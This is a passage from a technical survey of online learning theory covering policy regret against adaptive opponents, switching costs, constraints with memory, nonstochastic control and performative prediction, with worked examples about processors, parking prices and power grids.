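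For EXP3 with ten arms and m = 1, the bound is about 109,000 over a million rounds, or 0.11 a round. The learner doesn't need to know m to run the method, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. A learner that knows m can ignore the first m losses in each batch and choose a better batch length. Arora and colleagues show that, for linear losses, this reduces the growth to m^{1/3}.

### Why the slower rate is necessary

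In 2012 Arora and colleagues did not know whether another method could achieve regret of lower order than T^{2/3}. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues later showed that no method can if the learner sees only the losses of the actions it plays and incurs an extra loss of 1 for each switch, though their proof allowed losses to drift outside a fixed range.

In this construction, the losses of both actions follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T^{−1/3}. While the learner stays with one action, it can't tell whether that action is the lower one. Only switching gives it any information, and the random movement between rounds mostly hides the gap. Detecting the gap takes about T^{2/3} switches, each of which adds 1 to the learner's loss. If the learner doesn't look for the better action, it may lose an extra T^{−1/3} a round, which also adds up to T^{2/3}. For a million rounds,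 the gap is 0.01 and both totals are about 10,000.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1. It replaced the ordinary random walk with one that adds new noise to the value from a chosen earlier round. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128 and then the start. The value in round 180 therefore contains four noise terms instead of 180, and over a million rounds no value contains more than 20. This keeps the losses from drifting far, but staying with one action still reveals very little about the other.

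Seeing the loss of every action helps if the adversary's only reaction is a penalty for switching, but it doesn't help against every adversary with a short memory. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove this with an adversary that applies the loss for the learner's previous action one round late. All of the current losses then include the same delayed loss, so seeing them all reveals only the loss of the previous action. The learner therefore faces the bandit problem again, even though m = 1.

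The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret for a fixed number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Learner sees every current loss | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | √T | T^{2/3} |
| Fixed memory of one or more rounds | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Even a learner that sees the current loss of every configuration y sees only f_t(x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, y), the loss of switching to y now, and not f_t(y, ..., y), the loss if it had used y from the start. Kim and colleagues show that if the learner could see the latter, its policy regret would again grow as √T. Their learner gives more probability to configurations that would have done well if used from the start. It only occasionally draws a new configuration, so few rounds are affected by a change. With ten configurations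 and m = 5, its policy regret over a million rounds is at most about 6,900, compared with a bound of about 327,000 for mini-batched EXP3.

But to get this information, an operator has to run every configuration in its own copy of the environment. When only the results of actual deployment are available, Kim and colleagues also use batches, and their bound returns to T^{2/3}. In both cases the whole system must forget, so clearing a model's stored context isn't enough if its old code is still in the folder.

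### When static regret is still informative

Static regret is practical because it can be calculated from the recorded functions alone, without the results of histories that never happened. Mini-batching also starts from an algorithm with low static regret, so work on static regret is still useful when opponents react.

If the reaction is negligible, the two scores are nearly the same. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a small investor, whose trades have no measurable effect on share prices. The investor can use yesterday's prices to work out what another share would have earned, but a fund large enough to move the market cannot, because different trades would have changed those prices.

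Static regret can also be informative when the opponent reacts slowly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues consider two players who both use learning algorithms with low static regret. They call an algorithm stable if changing the other player's last m actions has little effect on its choices. If S(T) is the total effect over the game, then

policy regret ≤ static regret + c·S(T),

where c depends on the payoffs. For EXP3 and the standard multiplicative-weights algorithm, S(T) is at most m√T. Two such players therefore have low regret on both scores, and the conflict in the earlier example cannot arise. The opponents in that example change the rewards abruptly, whereas a stable learner adjusts gradually.

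This version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m actions, although the opponent's algorithm may use the whole history. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that a change in the first round can affect the opponent's play long after m rounds have passed. They also object to comparing the learner only with fixed actions, since a good strategy in a repeated game usually responds to the opponent.

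In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses every round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If both keep static regret low, they end up defecting and get 0.2 a round each. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they get 0.6 a round each. But their static regret is linear, because defecting would have given a higher payoff in every round against the other player's recorded moves.

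Liu and colleagues instead compare a player with strategies that respond to past play, taking into account how the opponents would have responded to those strategies. Tit-for-tat has sublinear regret by this measure. In general, a player can achieve sublinear regret only if the benchmark strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponents depend less on older rounds.

Limiting how many rounds an opponent looks back does not limit its memory of the learner's actions, because the opponent can store information in its own actions. For example, suppose it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every round after that.

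### Comparing with a changing plan

A fixed action can also be a poor benchmark in simpler games. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example with two actions, each of which has a loss of 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A learner that repeats one action for all T rounds has a total loss of T − 1 but zero policy regret, because repeating the other action would have led to the same loss. Alternating between them would have led to no loss. The problem does show up in static regret, which is T − 1 because the other action had zero loss in every recorded round.

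Malik and colleagues therefore define complete policy regret, which compares the learner with every possible sequence of actions. No learner can guarantee that this regret is sublinear, even against an oblivious adversary. If a coin toss in each round decides which of two actions has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0, the learner's expected loss is T/2, while the best sequence has no loss.

"Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits" shows that low policy regret is achievable when the average loss of an action is a fixed function of how often the learner has played it in the last m rounds, including the current one. A recommendation system could be an example, since a viewer may tire of a type of film after seeing it too often. With K actions and T rounds, the paper's algorithm has complete policy regret of at most order mK√T, and no algorithm can do better than order √(mKT),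 up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm uses the fact that some schedule repeating every √T rounds is nearly optimal. There are K^{√T} such schedules, too many to try. But the learner can calculate the loss of any of them from mK numbers, the average loss of each action at each possible count. It estimates these numbers and discards schedules that look worse than the rest.

The result is mainly theoretical for now. Sorting through the schedules takes too much computation, and the constant in the bound is 1,200. With two actions and m = 2, the bound exceeds T until the game has lasted several billion rounds.

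### Opponents who respond to a whole policy

In a Markov game, the players' actions also change the state they face next. In each episode, the learner chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, and the opponent responds with its own policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of a government that sets taxes and citizens who may respond by moving elsewhere. If the citizens always choose their best response to the current tax policy, policy regret compares the government's results with the best it could have achieved by committing to one policy.

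Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that limiting the opponent's memory is not enough in these games. If the opponent's rule can change between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with episode length. Even if the rule never changes, the opponent may respond to each policy in a completely different way, so the learner has to try them one by one. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are 2^100 policies, so policy regret can grow linearly over any realistic number of episodes.

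They therefore also require the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies. The learner can then apply what it finds out about one policy to others, which reduces policy regret to order √T. This is better than T^{2/3} because the opponent's rule stays the same, whereas the lower bound for bandits relies on losses that keep drifting. Similarly, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that regret for bandits with switching costs is only slightly above √T if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

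*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which the learner sees only part of the state. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. It plays that policy for a stretch of episodes, and the maximum length of a stretch doubles each time. If the results contradict the model, it ends the stretch early and chooses again.

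For episodes of fixed length, the opponent's memory then adds only about m log T to the regret, compared with mT/τ under mini-batching. Arora also covers opponents who never forget completely but give exponentially less weight to older policies. The learner must still get enough information from what it sees, and the opponent must respond smoothly. An official who imposes a permanent ban when a price passes some threshold does not meet these conditions.

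## Constraints that depend on recent decisions

A processor's temperature depends on the power it has drawn over the last few seconds as well as on the power it draws now. Nobody reacts to the operator's choices, yet past choices still affect whether the next one is safe. Constraints of this kind lie between the oblivious and the adaptive case. An oblivious adversary fixes every function g_t before play begins, but g_t takes the last m + 1 actions as its input:

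g_t(x_{t−m}, ..., x_t) ≤ 0.

Abdullah and colleagues also give the examples of battery wear, which depends on how deeply the operator has been discharging the battery, and energy budgets that cover several time slots. The loss f_t may depend on the same window of actions.

Researchers call this setting online convex optimization with memory. It goes back to Anava, Hazan and Mannor (2013), in *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage*, who considered only losses. After each round, their learner knows what it would have lost with any other sequence of m + 1 actions, so it can calculate f_t(y, ..., y), the loss under constant play, without playing y. This removes the obstacle behind the T^{2/3} rate for opponents with a short memory, and Anava and colleagues reduced policy regret from that rate to order √T for convex Lipschitz losses.

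### A benchmark that plays the same action throughout

Suppose a processor can draw up to 100 watts, but its average over the last four rounds must not exceed 60, so m = 3. After three rounds at 90 watts, the operator cannot meet the limit in the fourth, because even switching the processor off would leave the average at 67.5. If the benchmark had to be safe after the operator's own history, as in static regret, no power level would qualify.

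Abdullah and colleagues instead require the benchmark x to satisfy g_t(x, ..., x) ≤ 0 in every round, meaning that a processor that had always run at x would have stayed within the limit. Any x up to 60 watts meets this condition. The benchmark therefore accounts for its own effects on the constraint, as policy regret does for losses. The learner's violation still depends on the decisions it actually made.

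The same definition resolves the earlier parking example, in which a council limited price changes to 50 cents a quarter. With memory, the constraint is g_t(x_{t−1}, x_t) = |x_t − x_{t−1}| − 0.5. At (x, x) it equals −0.5, so every constant price is allowed, however far the city's own price has moved.

However, a constant action can be a weak benchmark. A processor that alternates between two rounds at 90 watts and two at 30 also averages exactly 60 watts in every window. If demanding jobs arrive in the same pattern, this cycle may do better than any constant level, but it doesn't count as a benchmark because it isn't constant.

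### How far the real history is from constant play

The algorithm that Abdullah and colleagues published in March 2026 runs a penalty method like that of Sinha and Vaze on the memoryless functions

f̂_t(x) = f_t(x, ..., x) and ĝ_t(x) = g_t(x, ..., x).

The running total V now adds up the positive parts of ĝ_t(x_t), and the penalty on it is λV², with λ = 1/√T.

The algorithm thus treats the learner as if it had always played its current action. This can overstate or understate the violation. In the cycle of 90 and 30 watts, V rises by 30 in every 90-watt round, although the processor never breaks its limit. If the operator cuts the power to 50 watts after a long run at 90, ĝ_t immediately falls below zero, but the true average stays above 60 for two rounds.

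The error is small if the learner changes its action slowly. If power changes by at most 1 watt a round, the last four levels differ from the current one by at most 3, 2, 1 and 0 watts, so their average differs from the current level by at most 1.5 watts.

In general, let L be the Lipschitz constant of g_t as a function of all m + 1 actions, and suppose the learner never moves farther than s in one round. The action from j rounds ago is then at most js away from the current one, so

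|g_t(x_{t−m}, ..., x_t) − g_t(x_t, ..., x_t)| ≤ L√(s² + (2s)² + ... + (ms)²) ≤ Lm^{3/2}s.

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate takes steps of order D/√T, so the differences add up to at most order LDm^{3/2}√T over T rounds.

The penalty method needs AdaGrad's changing learning rates, so its early steps can be much longer than its later ones. If s_t is the length of the step in round t, the differences add up to at most

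Lm^{3/2}√(T Σ s_t²).

With AdaGrad, s_t² is at most D²/2 times the ratio of the latest squared gradient to the sum of all squared gradients so far. Each of these ratios is at most the increase in the logarithm of that sum, so Σ s_t² is of order log T. The length of the learner's path is therefore at most of order √(T log T), and the total difference is of order m^{3/2}√(T log T).

The calculation is the same for losses. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) also turns memory into a penalty on movement. In its setting, the number of recent decisions that affect the loss can vary from round to round, and the benchmark's action may change too.

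### The price of memory

Adding this difference to the memoryless bounds gives the result of Abdullah and colleagues:

- Regret is of order m^{3/2}√(T log T).
- Cumulative constraint violation is of the same order or of order T^{3/4}, whichever is larger.

The T^{3/4} bound on V comes from the quadratic penalty. The learner's regret may be as low as about −T, so the proof only bounds λV² by order T. With λ = 1/√T, V is then at most of order T^{3/4}.

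For the processor, with m = 3 and constants left out, the bounds on regret and violation are both about 1,600 over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, they are about 19,000 and 32,000. Without memory, Sinha and Vaze's exponential penalty gives a better violation rate, but Abdullah and colleagues use the quadratic penalty because its weight grows more slowly, which keeps the logarithm of the gradients small. If only the losses have memory, the violation rate is T^{3/4} for any m. In that case, if the memory is also short (up to about four rounds in a game of a million), they can use the exponential penalty and reduce the rate to √T, up to factors of m and log T.

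The proof requires full information and functions that are convex, bounded and Lipschitz in all their arguments. Full information here means that after each round, the operator has to know how hot the processor would have been if earlier decisions had been different. This requires a reliable thermal model as well as a thermometer.

The benchmark is meaningful only if the adversary is oblivious. An adaptive adversary might have chosen different functions if the learner had always played x, so we couldn't tell from g_t(x, ..., x) whether x would have been safe.

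### Controlling a system under constraints

The closest earlier result comes from nonstochastic control, which studies systems under disturbances that need not follow any statistical law. The state s_t might be a drone's height and speed. It changes according to

s_{t+1} = As_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where u_t is the control input and w_t is a disturbance such as wind. The matrices A and B are known, so the learner can work out each disturbance once it sees the next state.

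The learner keeps a fixed response to the state that stabilizes the system, adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances to it, and learns only the weights. The state is linear in these weights. Learning the response to the state directly would destroy convexity, because the state depends on repeated products of that response. The fixed response shrinks old effects by a constant factor each round, so a memory of order log T is enough, and everything older adds only a constant to the total error.

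In *Online Nonstochastic Control with Adversarial and Static Constraints* (2023), Liu, Yang and Ying compared the learner with the best fixed linear response that meets the constraints on its own trajectory. They proved that regret and cumulative violation are both of order T^{2/3}log²T, without Slater's condition. For m = log T, the regret rate of Abdullah and colleagues is √T log²T, which is ten times smaller at a million rounds. Their violation rate, T^{3/4}, is also smaller up to about 10^49 rounds. Liu, Yang and Ying's rate exceeds T, and is therefore uninformative, until about 24 million rounds. All these comparisons ignore constants.

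The comparison is different if safe rounds may offset unsafe ones. Under Slater's condition, Liu and colleagues keep long-term violation below a constant, with regret of order √T log³T. They tighten each constraint by a margin of order log³T/√T. Over T rounds, the resulting slack cancels the violation that builds up while the algorithm learns, and the tightening adds regret of at most order √T log³T.

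In tests of the algorithms, a simulated drone had to stay above moving obstacles while the wind pushed it down. Cumulative constraint violation stopped growing soon after the start. However, the required height followed a smooth wave, which is much easier to track than a worst-case sequence.

If the constraint is known and never changes, the learner can avoid ever violating it. *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* (2020) does this with a buffer zone. In the notation above, an action with g(x_t, ..., x_t) ≤ −Lm^{3/2}s also satisfies the constraint on the real history, because g(x_t, ..., x_t) differs from the value of g on that history by at most Lm^{3/2}s. A wider buffer gives more protection but excludes more good actions, which raises regret.

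| Method | Regret | Violation | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | m^{3/2}√(T log T) | Cumulative: the same or T^{3/4}, if larger | Full information |
| Liu and colleagues, cumulative score | T^{2/3}log²T | Cumulative: T^{2/3}log²T | Known, stabilizable linear system |
| Liu and colleagues, long-term score | √T log³T | Long-term: constant | The same, and Slater's condition |
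| Buffer zones | √T, up to logarithms | None | Known, fixed linear constraints with slack |

### What predictions can add

Forecasts of coming losses and constraints can lower the bounds, even if the learner doesn't know in advance how accurate they are. Since x_t affects every round from t to t + m, the learner needs forecasts for all of them. Abdullah and colleagues collect everything x_t will affect into a single function of x_t. The gradient of this function arrives in pieces over the following m rounds, so a problem with memory becomes one with delayed feedback. The learner uses forecasts in place of the pieces that haven't arrived yet.

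Let E_f and E_g be the total squared forecast errors for losses and constraints. Regret is then of order √E_f, and cumulative violation is of order (√E_g + m) log T. With perfect forecasts, regret stays below a constant and violation is of order m log T, or about 41 for the processor over a million rounds. With useless forecasts, regret is of order m²√T and violation is of order m²√T log T. In the same game, this violation is about 124,000, four times the figure without forecasts, although it grows more slowly in the long run.

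In return, each function must be a sum of separate linear pieces, one for each action in the window. The benchmark must also satisfy g_t^i(x) ≤ 0 for every piece i, whereas before only the sum had to be at most zero.

Splitting a constraint into pieces that the benchmark must satisfy separately can exclude the best action. Suppose an engine's power x_t is between 0 and 1, and the constraint 2x_t − x_{t−1} − 1 ≤ 0 lets it exceed half power only if it has warmed up in the previous round. Constant full power is allowed, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. But if the constraint is split into 2x_t − 1 ≤ 0 and −x_{t−1} ≤ 0, the first piece limits the benchmark to half power. Low regret against that benchmark is then weak evidence that the learner has used the engine well.

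### Effects that fade but never end

A window of m + 1 rounds is only an approximation for heat. If a processor keeps 90% of its excess heat from one round to the next, the power it drew 20 rounds ago still has about 12% of its original effect. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, therefore let losses depend on the whole past through a history h_t that follows

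h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t.

For the processor, the history amounts to x_t + 0.9x_{t−1} + 0.81x_{t−2} and so on. They measure the influence of the past by its memory capacity, which in the simplest version is

H = Σ k‖A^k‖.

Here ‖A^k‖ is the largest share of an action's effect that can remain after k rounds. The factor k appears because a learner that moves one unit per round can be k units away from the action it took k rounds earlier. If it moves at most s per round, its loss differs from the loss under constant play by at most LHs. If a share ρ of earlier effects remains after each round, H = ρ/(1 − ρ)², which is 90 for ρ = 0.9 and 9,900 for ρ = 0.99.

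For fixed Lipschitz constants, policy regret is of order √(HT), and no learner can do better on some problems. With a window of m rounds, the best worst-case rate is m√T after accounting for how m affects the Lipschitz constant. The bound of Abdullah and colleagues is larger by a factor of √(m log T), partly because Kumar and colleagues use a learning rate that shrinks as memory gets longer, so their learner moves less.

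The lower bound uses the fact that a learner cannot change its past actions. The adversary divides the game into blocks of m rounds and tosses a coin for each block before play begins. The coin decides whether high or low actions incur high loss in that block. The losses in the block depend only on actions up to its first round, so the learner sees the result of the toss too late to respond. The learner can gain or lose about m^{3/2} in each block, and there are T/m blocks. By chance, one constant action ends up ahead by about m^{3/2}√(T/m) = m√T.

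Kumar and colleagues apply the framework to an online version of performative prediction, the study of predictions and decisions that change the data they depend on. The data distribution follows

p_{t+1} = ρp_t + (1 − ρ)D(x_t),

where D is the distribution map. In the parking example, demand at a price of zero was 110 when the city had long charged $4, and would settle at 115 if it charged $3. With ρ = 0.9, demand would rise to 110.5 after one quarter at $3 and to about 112.6 after seven.

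The bound on policy regret is of order √T, with a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ) for slow adjustment, so raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about three times as large. However, the learner must know both ρ and D, and the decision may only shift the data in proportion to x. A city rarely knows this much about its drivers. The theorem also covers only losses. The bound on the difference from constant play would also hold for a constraint function, but a full guarantee would need a method for keeping the memoryless violation low as well.

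### Storage, and effects that outlast the game

*Optimal Regret for Online Storage Control via Cumulative Policies* (Asgari and Neely, 2026) shows exactly how the guarantee weakens as the effects of decisions last longer. The learner manages a store, such as a battery, that keeps a share α of its contents each round. New supplies arrive in amounts between 0 and 1, and the learner can withdraw only what is left. It sees the stock before acting, so it can always satisfy this constraint by capping its withdrawals. The benchmark is the best fixed rule for how much of each arrival to withdraw after one round, two rounds and so on.

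With retention time τ = 1/(1 − α), the best possible regret is of order

√T × min(T, τ)^{3/2}.

The lower bound again uses coin tosses made before play begins. In each block, the store fills up and the learner then pays to hold the stock without knowing whether the stock will later earn a reward. About τ units are at stake for about τ rounds, so each block is worth about τ². There are about T/τ blocks, so the lower bound is about τ²√(T/τ) = τ^{3/2}√T.

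The stock can reach about τ units, so total costs can reach order τT. Regret is about √(τ/T) as a share of these costs. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this share is 3% for a retention time of 10 rounds and 32% for 1,000 rounds. Once the retention time is as long as the game, regret can be of order T², as large as the total costs, and no learner can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero.

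None of these guarantees cover irreversible effects. If an action's effect never fades, ‖A^k‖ stays at 1 and the memory capacity is 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., which is infinite. A finite window would have to cover the whole game, and with m = T the bound of Abdullah and colleagues exceeds T². The control results do not apply either, because they need a response that makes old effects fade. A battery's temperature can meet these conditions, but its permanent loss of capacity from wear cannot.

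Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this problem, because a learner can do permanent damage while slowly approaching the right action. In the earlier example, the first action made every later constraint unsatisfiable, so no second step could help. Plaut and colleagues find that every earlier guarantee of sublinear regret in reinforcement learning relies on some restrictive assumption, most often that the learner can make up for any error by performing well enough later.

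## Constraints set by the learner's effect on its environment

The results for constraints with memory assume that the constraint functions are fixed before play begins and take only the learner's recent actions as input. Many real limits come from data that depend on what the learner has deployed. In the parking example, each price produces its own demand data and therefore its own limit, and a real city usually doesn't know how the limit depends on the price.

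### Distribution maps and sensitivity

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard description of a learner's effect on its environment, but for losses only. In one of their examples, a bank expects an applicant to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They use a distribution map D, where D(x) is the distribution of the data that decision x produces.

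The map can stand for any kind of response, as long as similar decisions lead to similar data. Perdomo and colleagues call a map ε-sensitive if

W(D(x), D(y)) ≤ ε‖x − y‖ for all decisions x and y.

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the parking example, the sensitivity ε is 5 points of demand for every dollar the meters have been charging. If the data don't depend on the decision, ε is 0.

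A model that affects its own data can be good in two senses. It is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that it produces.

A coin whose bias depends on the forecast shows the difference. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster sees a signal X, which is +1 or −1, and gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + θX. The true chance is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so a larger θ makes the coin more biased. The loss is the squared error.

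- The stable forecast has θ = 0.25. When the signal is +1, it gives heads a 75% chance, and heads come up 75% of the time.
- The optimal forecast has θ = 1/3. When the signal is +1, it gives heads an 83% chance, and heads come up only 77% of the time.

The optimal forecast is exaggerated, but it has a slightly lower expected loss (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this steering rather than learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because a learner cannot tell from the data a stable model produces that a better model exists.

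The idea is older than machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates the forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that some forecast still comes true after publication if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

Learners usually look for a stable model by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and fit again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε is less than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β is the most its slope can change when the data move by one unit. Curvature keeps the best model from moving far when the data shift a little.

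If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge however weakly the data respond to the decision. Suppose the decision x lies between −1 and 1, the data value is z = εx with ε > 0, and the loss is zx. After any positive decision, z is positive, so the learner moves to −1. Then z is negative, so the learner moves to 1, and it keeps alternating between the two. The stable decision is 0, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

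Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) showed in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* that standard methods such as stochastic gradient descent also find the stable point, without exact refitting, and converge nearly as fast as they would on fixed data. The shift in the data adds an error to each step, but this error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the stable point.

### When the limit depends on the decision

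In this framework the constraints stayed fixed. In 2023, Wang and colleagues let them move as well. Their constraint is

Gx ≤ E[w], where w has the distribution D_g(x).

The matrix G is fixed, and the limit on the right is an average over data that the decision produces. A second sensitivity, ε_g, measures how far these data can move per unit change in the decision. The average can't move farther than the data, so ε_g also bounds how fast the limit moves.

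The parking example has this form. If drivers are used to a price of x′, demand at a price of zero is 130 − 5x′, and each dollar charged now removes another 10 points. Keeping occupancy at or below 80% therefore requires

10x ≥ 50 − 5x′.

Wang and colleagues define two solutions, which correspond to the stable and optimal models:

- A constrained equilibrium x_s has the lowest loss among the decisions allowed by the limit that x_s produces, with the loss averaged over the data that x_s produces.
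- A constrained optimum x_o has the lowest loss among all decisions x that satisfy their own limits, with each decision scored on its own data.

In the parking example, both are $3.33, the lowest price at which the block stays at 80% once drivers have adjusted. They can differ when there is more than one way to meet the constraint. Suppose a shop sells two goods at prices x₁ and x₂ and wants to keep x₁² + x₂² low. The sum of the two prices must cover the shop's costs, which are $2 plus half of x₁. Costs rise with x₁ because a higher price for the first good means fewer sales and a higher cost per unit.

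| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equilibrium | $1.33 | $1.33 | $2.67 | 3.56 |
| Constrained optimum | $0.80 | $1.60 | $2.40 | 3.20 |

At the equilibrium, the shop treats its costs as given, and splitting the $2.67 equally between the two prices covers them with the lowest loss. The optimum has a lower first price because raising that price raises costs. But a shop at the optimum that looked only at its latest costs would switch to two prices of $1.20, which also add up to $2.40 and have a loss of only 2.88. Charging those prices would raise its costs to $2.60, leaving it 20 cents short.

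An equilibrium always satisfies the limit it produces, so its only disadvantage is a higher loss than the optimum's. The optimum can achieve its lower loss partly by moving the limit, which is harmless when the limit concerns production costs but not when it is a safety standard.

These limits apply to averages. A block that is 80% full on average may have no free spaces at busy times. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) instead considers limits that must hold with high probability, such as a free space in at least 95% of hours, where the decision determines the probabilities. A solution must again be self-consistent, meaning it is the best decision among those allowed under the probabilities it produces.

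### Repeated constrained minimization

The natural way to look for an equilibrium is to retrain with the latest constraint as well as the latest data. Wang and colleagues call this repeated constrained minimization. In each round, the learner deploys the decision with the lowest loss under the data and the limit that its last decision produced. This converges to a unique equilibrium if

εβ/γ + L·ε_g < 1.

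The first term is the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. In the second, L is the most that the best allowed decision can move when the limit moves by one unit:

L = √(β_x / (γ·λ_min)).

Here β_x is the greatest curvature of the loss, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ. For a single constraint, λ_min is the squared length of G. With two constraints, it is close to zero when they are nearly parallel, and a small shift in one limit can then move their intersection a long way.

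The proof changes the loss data and the limit one at a time. If two learners' last decisions were one unit apart, the difference in the loss data separates their next decisions by at most εβ/γ, and the difference in the limits adds at most L·ε_g. If the sum of these bounds, q, is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between the learners' decisions by at most q. A learner at the equilibrium stays there, so the other learner converges to it.

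The theorem also requires the rows of G to be linearly independent, so the constraint cannot include both a floor and a ceiling on the same price.

In the parking example, q is the drivers' delayed response divided by their immediate one, or 5/10. The theorem needs a curved loss, but minimizing the square of the price leads to the same choices as minimizing the price. If the city has long charged $4, it next charges $3, then $3.50, $3.25 and $3.38, and the price approaches $3.33. If the delayed response were stronger than the immediate one, the price would swing more widely each time.

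Each new price exactly meets the limit that the last price produced, but may violate the limit it produces itself. Once drivers have adjusted, a price of $3 leaves the block 85% full, $3.50 leaves it 77.5% full, and $3.25 leaves it 81.25% full. In general, a decision that meets the previous limit violates its own by at most ε_g times the distance the learner has just moved. When q is below 1, these distances shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so cumulative violation stays below a constant (6.67 points in the parking example) however long the game lasts.

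The condition can't be weakened in general. Wang and colleagues show this with a single variable x, the loss x² and the constraint x ≥ a·x′, where x′ is the last decision and a is a positive number. From a positive start, the learner always chooses the smallest allowed value, so it multiplies x by a each round. Here ε is 0, L is 1 and ε_g is a, so the theorem's condition is a < 1, which is exactly when repeated minimization converges.

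### How far the equilibrium is from the optimum

Wang and colleagues also bound the distance between any equilibrium and any optimum:

‖x_o − x_s‖ ≤ 2(L_z·ε + ε_g·√d·‖λ‖) / (γ(1 − L·ε_g·√d)²).

Here d is the number of constraints, and L_z is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The vector λ contains the multipliers at the equilibrium, which measure how fast the loss would fall as each constraint is loosened. The proof requires L·ε_g·√d < 1.

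If the constraint data are fixed, the bound becomes 2L_z·ε/γ, the earlier result of Perdomo and colleagues. If only the constraint changes, the distance depends on how much the constraint raises the learner's loss. A constraint that doesn't affect the choice has a multiplier of zero and adds nothing to the numerator.

For the shop with two goods, the bound is about 3.2, while the actual distance is 0.6. The prices are below $2, so the bound is too loose to be very informative for that shop. It is more useful when ε and ε_g are small, because it then shrinks roughly in proportion to them.

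### Methods that take smaller steps

Repeated constrained minimization solves a whole constrained problem in every round. Wang and colleagues also study repeated dual ascent, which replaces the constraint with a multiplier λ, much like the changing weight in the penalty algorithms for adversarial constraints. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner deploys the decision that minimizes the loss plus λ times the amount by which it exceeds the limit, using the data from the last decision.
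2. It then works out which decision would have been best for the same λ under the new data.
3. If that decision would break the new limit, the learner raises λ in proportion to the excess. If there is slack, it lowers λ, but never below zero.

The size of the change in step 3 depends on a step size η. Dual ascent usually works with any small enough η, but this theorem requires η to be above a positive minimum when the data for the loss respond to the decision. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the right value of λ then moves as well, and a learner that changes λ too slowly may not keep up. They prove convergence for arbitrarily small steps when only the constraint data respond.

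Dual ascent can also break a constraint while λ is still too low. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization*, avoid this by taking a gradient step on the loss and projecting onto the set that the most recent limit allows. They describe the decisions as feasible throughout, in the sense that each satisfies the limit produced by the previous decision. As in the parking example, a decision can still break the limit it produces itself.

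For the loss x² and the constraint x ≥ a·x′, the three theorems have different ranges:

| Method | Work in each round | Convergence guaranteed for a below |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated constrained minimization | One constrained problem | 1 |
| Repeated dual ascent | Two unconstrained problems | 0.8 |
| Repeated projected gradient descent | One gradient step and one projection | 0.25 |

The projection method also has a minimum step size, in this case because the constraint moves. According to the 2025 paper, a shift in the allowed set can move the decision in a way that raises the objective by more than a tiny gradient step lowers it.

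In simple cases, only the proofs need these minimum step sizes, and smaller steps also work. With a = 0.2, the theorem for projected gradient descent covers steps between about 0.18 and 0.62, but a learner with a step of 0.01 still reaches the equilibrium because it reduces x by 2% in every round. Small steps can also work for dual ascent. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between x and a tenth of the last decision, and x must be at least 1 plus half of the last decision. Dual ascent then converges to the equilibrium, x = 2, with any small step, because the decision settles before the multiplier changes much.

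Small steps are a real disadvantage if the problem also changes for outside reasons. Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study a controller that follows a moving equilibrium using measurements of a system's output. Their test case is a power grid with equipment that responds to prices. The controller adjusts its decision and its multipliers together, and the bound on its long-run squared error has four sources:

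- Randomness in the data adds an error proportional to the step size.
- Measurement errors add an amount that smaller steps don't remove.
- Outside changes in the problem add an error that grows as the steps get smaller.
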